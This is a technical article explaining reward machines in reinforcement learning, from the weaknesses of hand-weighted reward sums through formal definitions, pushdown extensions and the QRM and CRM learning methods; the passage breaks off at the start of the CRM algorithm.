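# Reward machines as an alternative to hand-weighted reward functions

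## Weighted-sum rewards in continuous control and where they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training pushes it towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time, so whoever defines the reward largely decides what the agent learns to do.

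In continuous control, actions are real-valued quantities, such as the torques at a robot's joints. Designers usually define the reward at each step as a weighted sum of several terms, such as speed, energy use and posture, and choose the weights by hand. The problems with this approach are the argument for an alternative, the reward machine. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton, which is a set of stages with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the stage the task has reached.

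### Basic concepts

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by five items: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Such a reward is Markovian: it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, never on what happened earlier. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum

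G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The Q-function q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy would only have to pick the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the update

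Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the possible next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Q-learning can learn about one policy from steps taken by another, because the update uses the best next action regardless of what the agent actually did next. This is called off-policy learning, and several methods for reward machines depend on it.

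A robot's states and actions are continuous, so a table cannot hold a Q-value for each pair. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network and trains it on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. It needs one output per action, so it cannot handle continuous torques. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) adds a second network, the actor, which outputs a continuous action and is trained to choose actions with higher Q-values. SAC (soft actor-critic) is related to DDPG but also gives the policy a bonus for staying random, which keeps it exploring. PPO (proximal policy optimization) has no replay buffer. It improves the policy directly, using fresh experience from that same policy, and limits how much each update can change it.

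### What the weights look like

HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with six motorised joints, is a standard test. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation page of the library that distributes it, gives the reward at each step as

reward = 1 × forward velocity − 0.1 × ‖action‖²

The action is six torques, each between −1 and 1, and ‖action‖² is the sum of their squares. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second with every joint at half strength gets a reward of 5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 4.85 for that step. At full strength it gets 4.4. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. The reward is dense, meaning that it gives a signal at nearly every step. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step and nonzero only at, say, a finish line.

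With the weight 0.1, the penalty for full effort at all six joints equals the reward for 0.6 metres per second of speed. The physics of running does not determine that figure. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah*, a variant that reports speed and control cost separately, recovers the standard task with the weights 1.0 and 0.1, and a different ratio would define a different task for the same body.

Legged robots usually get many more terms. *HORIZON* (2026), a paper on training them, lists 14:

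| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | exp(−squared error / σ²) against the commanded horizontal velocity | +1.25 |
| Yaw velocity | the same for the commanded turning rate | +1.25 |
| Feet air time | time each foot spends off the ground, minus 0.5, summed | +0.2 |
| Vertical velocity | squared | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | squared | −0.05 |
| Flat orientation | squared tilt of the body | −2.5 |
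| Adaptive base height | squared height error | −5.0 |
| Hip deviation | absolute distance from default angles | −0.4 |
| Thigh and calf deviation | absolute distance from default angles | −0.04 |
| Action rate | squared change between successive actions | −0.02 |
| Normalized action smoothness | size of the change in the normalized action | −0.02 |
| Normalized joint power | torque times joint velocity, divided by mass | −0.00002 |
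| Normalized torque | squared | −0.0002 |
| Normalized joint acceleration | squared | −0.00000025 |

A robot that follows its commands perfectly receives 2.5 per step from the first two rows, and almost all the other rows subtract from that. The largest weight is 20 million times the smallest. Much of that gap comes from differences in units. Squared joint accelerations are very large, for example, so a tiny weight is used to make them comparable to the other terms.

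### Trade-offs that nobody states

The same weights also determine how much one error counts against another. If four hip joints each sit 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) off their default angle, the robot in the table loses 0.16 per step. If its body rides 10 centimetres too low, it loses 0.05. Slightly splayed hips are therefore penalised about three times as heavily as a serious sag. We can't tell from the weights whether the designers wanted that ratio or simply chose numbers that produced a good gait.

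Weights also vary between robots. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) train a 270-gram quadruped with 18 reward terms and penalise abrupt changes of action with a weight of −1.0, fifty times the figure in *HORIZON*. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which applies SAC to Unitree robots, gives accurate linear velocity a weight of 1.5 and accurate turning 0.75 for three quadrupeds, but uses 1.0 and 2.0 for the G1 humanoid, so turning goes from half the weight of linear velocity to double.

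Some designers try to use fewer reward terms. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) uses one seven-term reward for a quadruped on 13 kinds of terrain, dominated by +50 for success and −50 for failure. It still includes a bonus of 0.3 per step for moving forwards, active only early in training, to keep the robot from walking backwards to its goal.

Weighted-sum rewards tend to accumulate terms, each added to correct some misbehaviour. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated quadruped on velocity tracking alone. It learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed and high torque, which was too violent to try on a real robot. The hand-designed reward in their comparison adds 13 style terms to correct this. Their own method replaces those terms with a single style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of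 German Shepherd motion capture, but someone still has to choose the weights for style and task, which they set to 0.65 and 0.35.

Designers mostly choose reward weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had written a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with the learned policy.

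### How brittle the result is

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) already treated it as common knowledge that hand-engineered locomotion rewards are brittle and can give unexpected results after even a slight change. They kept the reward simple, mostly forward speed, and varied the terrain instead. Their simulated bodies learned to jump and crouch without reward terms for either.

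In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions, ten times each, and checked whether the ranking of the functions by true score stayed the same when the learner's settings changed.

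The ranking of reward functions hardly carried over from one setting to another. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Noise may account for some of this, since ten runs cannot separate reward functions that are nearly equal. But the extreme cases held up over 1,000 further runs, in which one function's average score lay between 4,965 and 20,234 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between 86,653 and 101,922 at 0.8 (90% bounds). Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 human-written rewards, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

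The participants were 30 practitioners and students with reinforcement-learning experience, and each had an hour to train the best agent they could. Sixteen submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-two tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts, but 15 of them had already tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The most common mistake was to score each state by how good it is and forget that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

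*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested hand-tuning of rewards in a continuous-control version of Lunar Lander, which has eight reward weights. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned the weights to match an expert's choices between pairs of filmed landings. They could see the return that each candidate reward gave to each landing, but they could not train a policy. The researchers then trained SAC agents on the final rewards. On average, agents touched down on the pad 20% of the time with rewards from the five participants who had only this information, and 63% of the time with rewards from the six who also saw a running score of agreement with the expert. The groups are very small, and the spread in the unaided group (a standard error of 0.20) would be consistent with one good reward and four useless ones. Tuning was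 slow in both groups, taking about 50 adjustments per person without the score and 44 with it.

A small change to a single weight can sharply degrade performance. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI agent made one change at a time to a quadruped's reward. Stronger stability penalties improved velocity tracking up to a weight of −10 but made it much worse at −12. Raising the weights on tracking increased the total reward to 174.1 while tracking got worse. Totals computed with different weights aren't comparable, so the reward curve can rise even when the robot performs worse.

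*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. Most of the rewards were still weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted coefficients. The paper also examines the hand-written rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters, both authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Scripts that hop backwards or rock in place earned comparable amounts on the walking and crawling tasks, so those rewards are at fault, not only the learning algorithm.

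ROGER, a method introduced in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025), keeps the weighted sum but uses a rule to set the weights during training. The designer gives each penalty a threshold, such as 0.2 radian of body roll, instead of a weight. ROGER divides each estimated penalty by its threshold, squares the results and adds them up. This sum, capped at 1, is the share of the total weight that moves from speed to the penalties. If roll is at half its threshold and pitch is at zero, speed has a weight of 0.75 and roll 0.25. If roll reaches its threshold, the weight on speed is zero.

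In simulation, a 60-kilogram quadruped trained this way reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 using fixed penalty weights from a grid search, and broke a threshold once in 50,000 steps. On a one-legged hopper, which is harder to balance, ROGER beat the default reward on distance by 20% but could not guarantee that the hopper would not fall. An engineer can at least look up or measure a limit in radians, unlike a weight of −0.05.

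### A task that needs memory

Better weights, whoever or whatever finds them, do not help when the right next move depends on the past. Take a robot that must run from point A to point B, 10 metres away, and back again, over and over. Let its state be its position x and velocity v. (HalfCheetah leaves x out of the observation by default, so a designer would first have to switch it on.)

Suppose a robot should travel back and forth between two points, A and B. A reward for forward velocity sends it past B and onwards. A reward of 1 for every step at either end lets it stand at A forever. A reward of 1 for each arrival at either end lets it rock back and forth across the edge of A. If a crossing takes 100 steps and one rock takes 10, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, shuttling between A and B returns about 0.58 and rocking returns about 9.5.

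No reward function of x and v alone solves the problem. Suppose the robot has stopped at the midpoint, x = 5 and v = 0. It should go right if it last touched A and left if it last touched B. Under a Markovian reward, the expected return of going in either direction from this state does not depend on which end the robot touched last, so the reward cannot favour right after A and left after B. Giving the policy a memory would not help either, because in a Markov decision process some policy that depends only on the current state already achieves the best possible return.

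Velocity partly solves this problem. While the robot keeps moving, the sign of v shows its direction, and on a track with walls at A and B, rewarding speed in either direction would produce something like shuttling. This fails once the robot stops, slips or is pushed. The robot could also turn back at the midpoint, losing only the time it takes to turn.

The designer can fix the task by adding one bit, m, that records which end the robot touched last. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching B when m is A, or for reaching A when m is B, and m then switches to the end just reached. Rocking at A now gives no reward, and the reward is Markovian again, over (x, v, m). The two values of m are in effect the two states of a small reward machine.

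*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments there are tasks no Markovian reward can express, whether the task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. The theorem does not establish how often this limit affects practical tasks, but any task of the form "first A, then B" may be impossible to express when the state does not already show that A has happened.

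### The program behind the number

A designer can add m to the observations by hand and train as usual. The reward code then branches on m, and the two branches mirror each other, but the learner does not see this structure. It receives 0 for 99 steps and then, with luck, a 1, and it has to learn by trial and error how m affects the reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues object to the convention of hiding the reward function from the agent. They argue that it is reasonable to assume an agent does not know the physics of its environment, but that there is less reason to hide the reward function, since somebody had to program it. In HalfCheetah, for example, the simulator returns the speed term and the control cost separately as diagnostic information, but the standard algorithms train on their sum.

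In one example from the reward machine literature, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. The reward comes only on delivery, so a learner with only the reward signal gets nothing for finding the coffee. If the learner were also given the two stages, it could treat them as two shorter problems. The designer can instead add a bonus for picking up the coffee, but then has to choose its size, which means setting weights by hand again.

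## 1996 to 2018: from rewards for histories to the reward machine

In 1996, long before reward machines existed, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used coffee delivery as an example in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Their agent should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. The state in which the coffee arrives can look the same with or without a request, so the reward has to depend on history, as it does for the robot that runs between A and B. The paper deals with planning, where the program knows the transition probabilities and computes a policy instead of learning one.

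### Rewards for histories

They solved this by attaching numbers to formulas about the past, written in a temporal logic that adds a few time operators to "and", "or" and "not": *previously* (true one step ago), *once* (true now or at some earlier step), *always* and *since*. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far.

If G means "coffee arrives" and C means "someone asks for coffee", the formula "G and once C" rewards every delivery after a request, so a single request can lead to any number of rewards. The formula "G and previously (not G since C)" rewards only the first delivery after a request. A designer can also reward speed by giving r₁ for a delivery one step after the request, r₂ for a delivery within two steps and r₃ for one within three. A delivery after one step then earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃, and a delivery after three steps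 earns only r₃. The designer still chooses the sizes of these rewards.

Standard planning methods need a Markovian reward, so Bacchus and colleagues wrote an algorithm that builds an equivalent Markovian problem. It splits each state into copies and gives each copy a formula that records the relevant part of the history. It finds the relevant part by working backwards from the reward. For example, if "previously P" has to hold now, then P had to hold one step earlier.

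Suppose the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago, and P and Q are the only facts, which gives four states. A state where Q is false can't earn the reward at this step, so it needs only two copies, to record whether P was true one step ago, which will matter at the next step. A state where Q is true needs four copies, to record whether P was true one step ago and whether it was true two steps ago. There are two states of each kind, so the total grows from four states to twelve.

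In the worst case, the number of states grows by a factor of 2 to the power L, where L is the total length of the formulas. Some rewards need that much memory. To reward "P exactly n steps ago", an agent has to remember the last n values of P, which have 1,024 possible combinations when n = 10. Rewarding "once G" takes only one bit. A variant of the usual minimisation procedure for finite automata removes any unnecessary copies the algorithm makes. Each copy in effect already pairs a state of the world with a state of an automaton.

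### Temporal logic in reinforcement learning

Researchers later brought temporal logic into reinforcement learning. By 2018, a popular method was to translate a formula into a finite automaton, reward the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state (one that means "task done"), and run an ordinary learning algorithm on pairs of environment state and automaton state. The automaton state gives the agent the memory it needs, but the algorithm treats it as one more input and does not use the way the stages connect.

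*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) used the structure of the task, expressed in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL's operators (*next*, *until*, *eventually*, *always*) describe how events unfold from the current step onwards. The paper's method, LPOPL (LTL progression for off-policy learning), rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. For example, "eventually b, and after that eventually c" becomes "eventually c" once b has happened.

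If the agent must also learn "eventually d, and after that eventually c", this second task also reduces to "eventually c" once d occurs. LPOPL therefore keeps three Q-functions, one for each full task and one for "eventually c", and updates all three from every step the agent takes. The remaining formula plays the same role as the machine state in a reward machine. Like reward machines, LPOPL relies on event detectors to determine which propositions are true.

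LPOPL gives a reward of 1 when the agent satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and it accepts only tasks that the agent can complete in a finite number of steps. It therefore cannot handle a task in which a robot should patrol forever, or one that should give different rewards for different achievements.

### The definition of a reward machine

Later the same year, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues published *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which let the designer write the automaton directly and attach rewards to it. They reasoned that whoever programs the reward can also show the program to the learner. Ordinary reward code is hard for a learning algorithm to use because it can take any form, while an automaton always consists of a list of stages and a list of transitions. The argument applies to rewards written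 as a specification, not to approval given by a person watching the agent.

The authors tidied the definition in their longer 2020 paper, and later work mostly follows that version. The designer first chooses a finite set P of propositions, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". A reward machine over P then has five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states, one for each stage of the task.
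- u₀, the initial machine state, which belongs to U.
- F, a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, in which the task is over. F is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ, the transition function. It takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state, which may be terminal.
- δᵣ, the reward output. It takes a machine state and returns a reward function over (s, a, s′), where s is the environment state, a the action and s′ the next environment state.

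A label is the set of propositions that are true at a step. Two propositions allow four labels, including the empty one, and in every machine state δᵤ must map each label to exactly one successor.

The machine also needs a labelling function L, which connects it to the environment by turning a step (s, a, s′) into a label. In the 2018 version, L depended only on the state the agent had reached. In the later version, it depends on the whole step, so "the robot pushed the button" can also be an event.

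When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′ while the machine is in state u, three things happen:

1. The labelling function computes the label σ = L(s, a, s′).
2. The agent receives the reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′).
3. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).

The reward depends on the machine's state before the move. When an agent delivers the coffee, its reward therefore comes from the "carrying coffee" state, because the machine was still in that state at the moment of delivery.

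### Simple machines and general machines

A general reward machine outputs a reward function in each state, so the reward can depend on the details of the step, such as how much torque the robot used, as well as on the machine state and the label. For many tasks, a simple reward machine is enough. It outputs a number that depends only on the machine state and the label, such as a reward of 1 if a certain event happens in a certain stage.

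In automata theory, a Mealy machine attaches its outputs to transitions, and a Moore machine attaches them to states. Apart from the terminal states, a simple reward machine is a Mealy machine that outputs numbers, and a general reward machine is a Moore machine that outputs reward functions.

The original 2018 definition combined the two, with a separate reward function for every pair of machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues later dropped the pairs because one function per state can do the same work. Such a function receives (s, a, s′), so it can call the labelling function itself and work out which transition is about to happen. The same trick turns any simple machine into a general one:

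δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) = the number the simple machine gives for u and L(s, a, s′)

The choice is therefore one of convenience. Where the outputs are only numbers, the Mealy form sometimes needs fewer states.

### The coffee machine, step by step

The running example in both papers is a small office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time, picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square, and delivers it by stepping on the office square. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking anything. It takes a simple machine with two states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (carrying coffee), plus an end:

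| Machine state | What the label contains | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |

Suppose the agent wanders into the office first, then finds the coffee and comes back:

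| Step | Label | Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | { office } | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | { coffee } | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | { } | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | { office } | u₁ | end | 1 |

Steps 2 and 5 have the same label but different rewards, which no reward function of the agent's position alone could produce. If the agent had stepped on a decoration at step 4, the episode would have ended there with no reward.

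In the 2018 version of this machine, the edge from u₁ to the successful end gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent was at the office, even if a decoration broke on the same step. No agent could exploit this, because no square in the grid is both an office and a decoration, but the 2020 version adds the condition that no decoration breaks. Readers can check the machine's rules one at a time because they are laid out edge by edge.

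Branches are as easy to write as sequences in a reward machine. To ask for coffee and mail in either order, the designer uses four states (nothing yet, coffee only, mail only, both) and an end state. From the first state, the agent can get either item first. Policy sketches, a task format that Andreas, Klein and Levine published in 2017, list sub-goals in one fixed order, so a sketch that lists coffee first would force the agent to fetch the coffee first even when the agent is next to the mail.

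### A machine for HalfCheetah

Toro Icarte and colleagues also set HalfCheetah the task of running back and forth between A and B as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward is 1,000 for each completed lap, minus a small penalty at every step for the force the robot applies. One way to write this is with two propositions, "at A" and "at B", which the labelling function reads from the robot's horizontal position. Let a lap end on the return to A. The machine has two states:

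- u₀, heading for B. If the label contains "at B", the machine moves to u₁. Otherwise it stays.
- u₁, heading for A. If the label contains "at A", the machine moves back to u₀. Otherwise it stays.

There are no terminal states, and the time limit ends the episode. With the weight of 0.1 that Gymnasium uses by default for control cost, the two reward functions are

δᵣ(u₀)(s, a, s′) = −0.1 × ‖a‖²

δᵣ(u₁)(s, a, s′) = 1,000 × [at A] − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

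where [at A] is 1 if the label contains "at A" and 0 otherwise. The two machine states do the work of the added bit m, so rocking across the edge of A earns nothing.

The penalty keeps this machine from being simple. A simple machine with two states and four labels can output at most eight different numbers. The penalty depends on six real-valued torques and can take any value from 0 to 0.6, so it has to be part of the reward functions.

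Two hand-chosen weights remain, 1,000 and 0.1, and their ratio still matters. For a lap of 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and full effort at every joint, the final reward of 1,000 is worth about 135 at the start of the lap, and the penalties along the way are worth about 52. If the designer had set the lap reward at 100, it would be worth only 13.5 at the start, and standing still would be better than running at full effort.

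The general form also allows dense rewards. A designer could use forward velocity as the reward in u₀ and backward velocity in u₁, each with the control penalty subtracted, and drop the lap reward. Each state would then have a small weighted-sum reward of the usual kind, and the machine's current state would determine which one applies.

### Why the reward becomes Markovian

As with the bit m, the reward in these examples becomes Markovian once the machine state u is added to the environment state s. The cross-product is the decision problem whose states are the pairs (s, u). Its actions and discount factor are those of the original problem, and its transition probabilities are

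p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment changes state at random as before, and the machine then updates deterministically. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′). The transition and the reward depend only on the current environment and machine states, the action and the next environment state, because u already contains all the information about earlier steps that the reward depends on. Rewards stop when the machine reaches a terminal state.

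The cross-product is thus an ordinary Markov decision process, and any policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original problem with the machine attached. A robot stopped at the midpoint between A and B is now in one of two states, (midpoint, u₀) or (midpoint, u₁), and a policy can send it right in one and left in the other.

The agent has to see the machine state u for this to work. Adding u makes the learning problem only modestly larger when the machine is small. For example, 100 squares and two machine states make 200 pairs. A neural network needs only a few extra inputs.

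### The baseline learner

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to run a standard algorithm on the cross-product. With Q-learning, the agent keeps a value Q(s, u, a) for each environment state s, machine state u and action a. After each step it computes the label, the reward and the next machine state u′, then applies the usual update with the pair (s, u) in place of s. If the episode ends, the update omits the term with the maximum. Q-learning is still guaranteed to find an optimal policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. DQN, DDPG, SAC and PPO can be used in the same way, with u as part of the input.

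This baseline solves the memory problem, but the reward is still sparse. Suppose all values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first successful coffee delivery raises only the value of the final step, to 0.5. The second delivery along the same path raises the value of the step before it to 0.225. If the path takes 20 steps, the value of its first step doesn't change until the 20th delivery, and the agent has to make the first delivery by luck.

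The baseline also wastes experience. An agent that walks into the office without coffee has found a route it will need later, but the update changes only the value for u₀, where arriving at the office earns no reward. QRM (2018) and CRM (2020) use the designer's machine to compute what the same step would have earned in u₁, and learn from that as well. This made a large difference on the HalfCheetah task, where DDPG on the plain cross-product never did better than random behaviour.

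### What a finite machine can express

Toro Icarte and colleagues give three statements about which rewards a machine can represent.

**A reward machine needs only one state to represent any Markovian reward.** That state is u₀, and δᵣ(u₀) is the reward function itself. The standard HalfCheetah reward, forward velocity minus control cost, is therefore already a reward machine, but it has no structure for a learner to use. A designer can use both approaches by starting with a weighted sum in a one-state machine and splitting the state only where the task has stages.

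Reward machines can represent any reward that depends on the past only through which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression describes sequences using symbols, concatenation, choice and repetition, as in "any number of steps without coffee, then coffee, then any number of steps without the office, then the office". The result follows from a classical theorem that finite automata recognise exactly the patterns that regular expressions describe. These patterns include sequences, loops, either-or branches and prohibitions such as "never step on a decoration".

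**A reward machine cannot count without limit.** Suppose an agent should visit A any number of times, then visit C exactly as often. A machine with ten states cannot keep track of this. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 visits to A, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. From then on it treats them identically, though they require different numbers of visits to C. The same argument applies to any finite number of states.

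A reward machine can count up to a fixed limit if the designer gives each count its own state. In an episode of 1,000 steps no count can exceed 1,000, so a finite machine always exists. But a machine with that many states would be tedious to write and slow to learn with, since every extra machine state adds another copy of the environment to the cross-product.

The choice of propositions also limits a machine. Its transitions depend only on labels, so two histories that produce the same labels always leave it in the same state. If "halfway between A and B" is not a proposition, no stage can begin there. The 2018 paper therefore states the second and third results for patterns over propositions. The 2020 version states them over whole steps (s, a, s′), which in effect lets the designer pick any propositions the task requires.

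### Adding a stack

One way to overcome the counting limit is to give the machine more memory. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack, a list where the machine can add and remove symbols only at the top. At each step, the machine's state, the label and the top symbol determine the reward, the next state and what replaces the top symbol.

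With a stack, the machine can easily match visits to A with visits to C. It pushes a symbol for every visit to A, removes one for every visit to C, and gives a reward when the stack is empty.

A harder example is a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then go back the way it came. On the way in, the machine pushes each move onto a stack. If the agent goes up, up and right to reach the treasure, the stack holds right, up, up, with the latest move on top. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. The agent must therefore go left, down and down, and it gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the starting point. Any wrong move gives −1. A finite machine would need a separate state for every possible route.

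The machine can now recognise deterministic context-free languages, which include nested and mirrored patterns such as matching brackets. It is still weaker than the counting reward automata that Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024, which use counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, these automata can simulate any computer program.

The cost appears in the cross-product, whose states are now triples of environment state, machine state and stack contents. A stack has no maximum height, so there are infinitely many triples. Even in short episodes the number is very large. With four symbols and at most one push per step, the number of possible stacks after up to n steps is

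1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4ⁿ = (4ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 3

This is about 1.4 million for n = 10 and about 1.5 trillion for n = 20. Not every stack can occur in a given maze, but a table of Q-values still becomes unmanageable.

Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that see only the top k symbols of the stack. With k = 1 and four symbols, there are five possibilities (including the empty stack), however long the episode. This loses nothing in the maze, where the top symbol alone determines the correct move back, but in other tasks it hides information the agent needs. If the stack holds a list of rooms to clean, an agent that sees only the next room cannot collect the supplies for all of them in one trip. The paper tests whether k symbols are enough by solving the full problem and then checking that situations with the same top k symbols always have the same value and the same best actions.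 The test requires a limit on the height of the stack, and it cannot spare anyone the work of solving the full problem.

In the conference version of the paper, Varricchione and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned all three mazes, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest. A Q-learning agent with a counting automaton, which had to encode the route as a single very large number, also learned only the smallest. Episodes stopped at a limit on computing time, so some of the failures reflect slow computation as well as slow learning.

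In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, a stack held the types of location still to visit. The task was designed so that seeing further down the stack would help, but with plain Q-learning the agent that saw one stack symbol did best. The agent that saw two should in principle have done at least as well, but it had more situations to learn about and did not master the task in the time available. The second symbol sped up learning only with a hierarchical learner, which splits the task into sub-policies.

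The last test used a continuous world and PPO. An agent that could see one symbol from its pushdown machine's stack solved the task quickly on a 17 × 17 map and was the only agent to solve it consistently on a 20 × 20 map. Recurrent PPO, which has to learn what to remember, made some progress on the smaller map but did not catch up, and it made no progress on the larger one.

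## 2018 to 2020: updating every machine state from one step of experience

A reward machine's state does not affect how actions change the environment. A step east from a given square has the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, whether or not the agent is carrying coffee. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the next environment state depends only on the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a).

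The learner has a copy of the reward machine, so after one real step from s to s′, it can compute the label and look up the reward and next machine state that the step would have produced from each machine state. With a ten-state machine, one step gives ten training examples. Toro Icarte and colleagues built QRM on this idea in 2018 and CRM in 2020.

### QRM

QRM (Q-learning for reward machines) keeps a separate Q-function Qᵤ for each machine state u. After a step (s, a, s′), it applies this update to every one of them:

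Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a) ]

Here u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) is the state the machine would have moved to from u, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The estimate of future reward comes from Qᵤ′ because the agent would use that function to choose its next action. This term passes value from later stages to earlier ones. It is omitted if u′ is terminal or the episode ends. The agent chooses its actions using only the Q-function for the machine's actual state.

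QRM can also learn several tasks at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with three office tasks whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, so QRM keeps 13 Q-functions and updates all of them from each step. If the agent enters the office when it should be patrolling, the step is of little use for the patrol task, but it improves the Q-functions for both delivery tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest updating a random subset at each step when there are too many Q-functions to update them all.

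### The office before the coffee

In the earlier coffee machine example, u₀ means "no coffee yet" and u₁ means "carrying coffee". All values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Square Y is next to the office, and square X is one square further back. The agent steps from Y into the office without coffee. On a later walk, still without coffee, it steps from X to Y.

| Step | Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Target | New value |
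|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y to office | u₀ (real) | 0 | u₀ | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Y to office | u₁ (synthetic) | 1 | end | 1 | 0.5 |
| X to Y | u₀ (real) | 0 | u₀ | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | u₁ (synthetic) | 0 | u₁ | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.225 |

Each new value is halfway between the old value, which is zero in every row, and the target. QRM reaches 0.5 and 0.225 before the agent has picked up any coffee, while the baseline on the cross-product needs one complete delivery and most of a second to reach the same values.

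The learned value then spreads to u₀. Suppose that after more wandering the best value in u₁ at the coffee square has risen to 0.3. The first time the agent steps onto that square without already holding coffee, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁. The target is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the value of that step in u₀ rises to 0.135. The agent now prefers to fetch coffee, although it has never delivered any.

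### CRM

CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes its data. It keeps one Q-function over environment state, machine state and action. For each real step, it produces the set

{ (s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))) : ū in U }

Each entry lists the environment state, the machine state, the action, the reward, the next environment state and the next machine state. One entry is the real experience and the others are counterfactual, meaning that they record what would have happened had the machine been in another state. The algorithm runs as follows:

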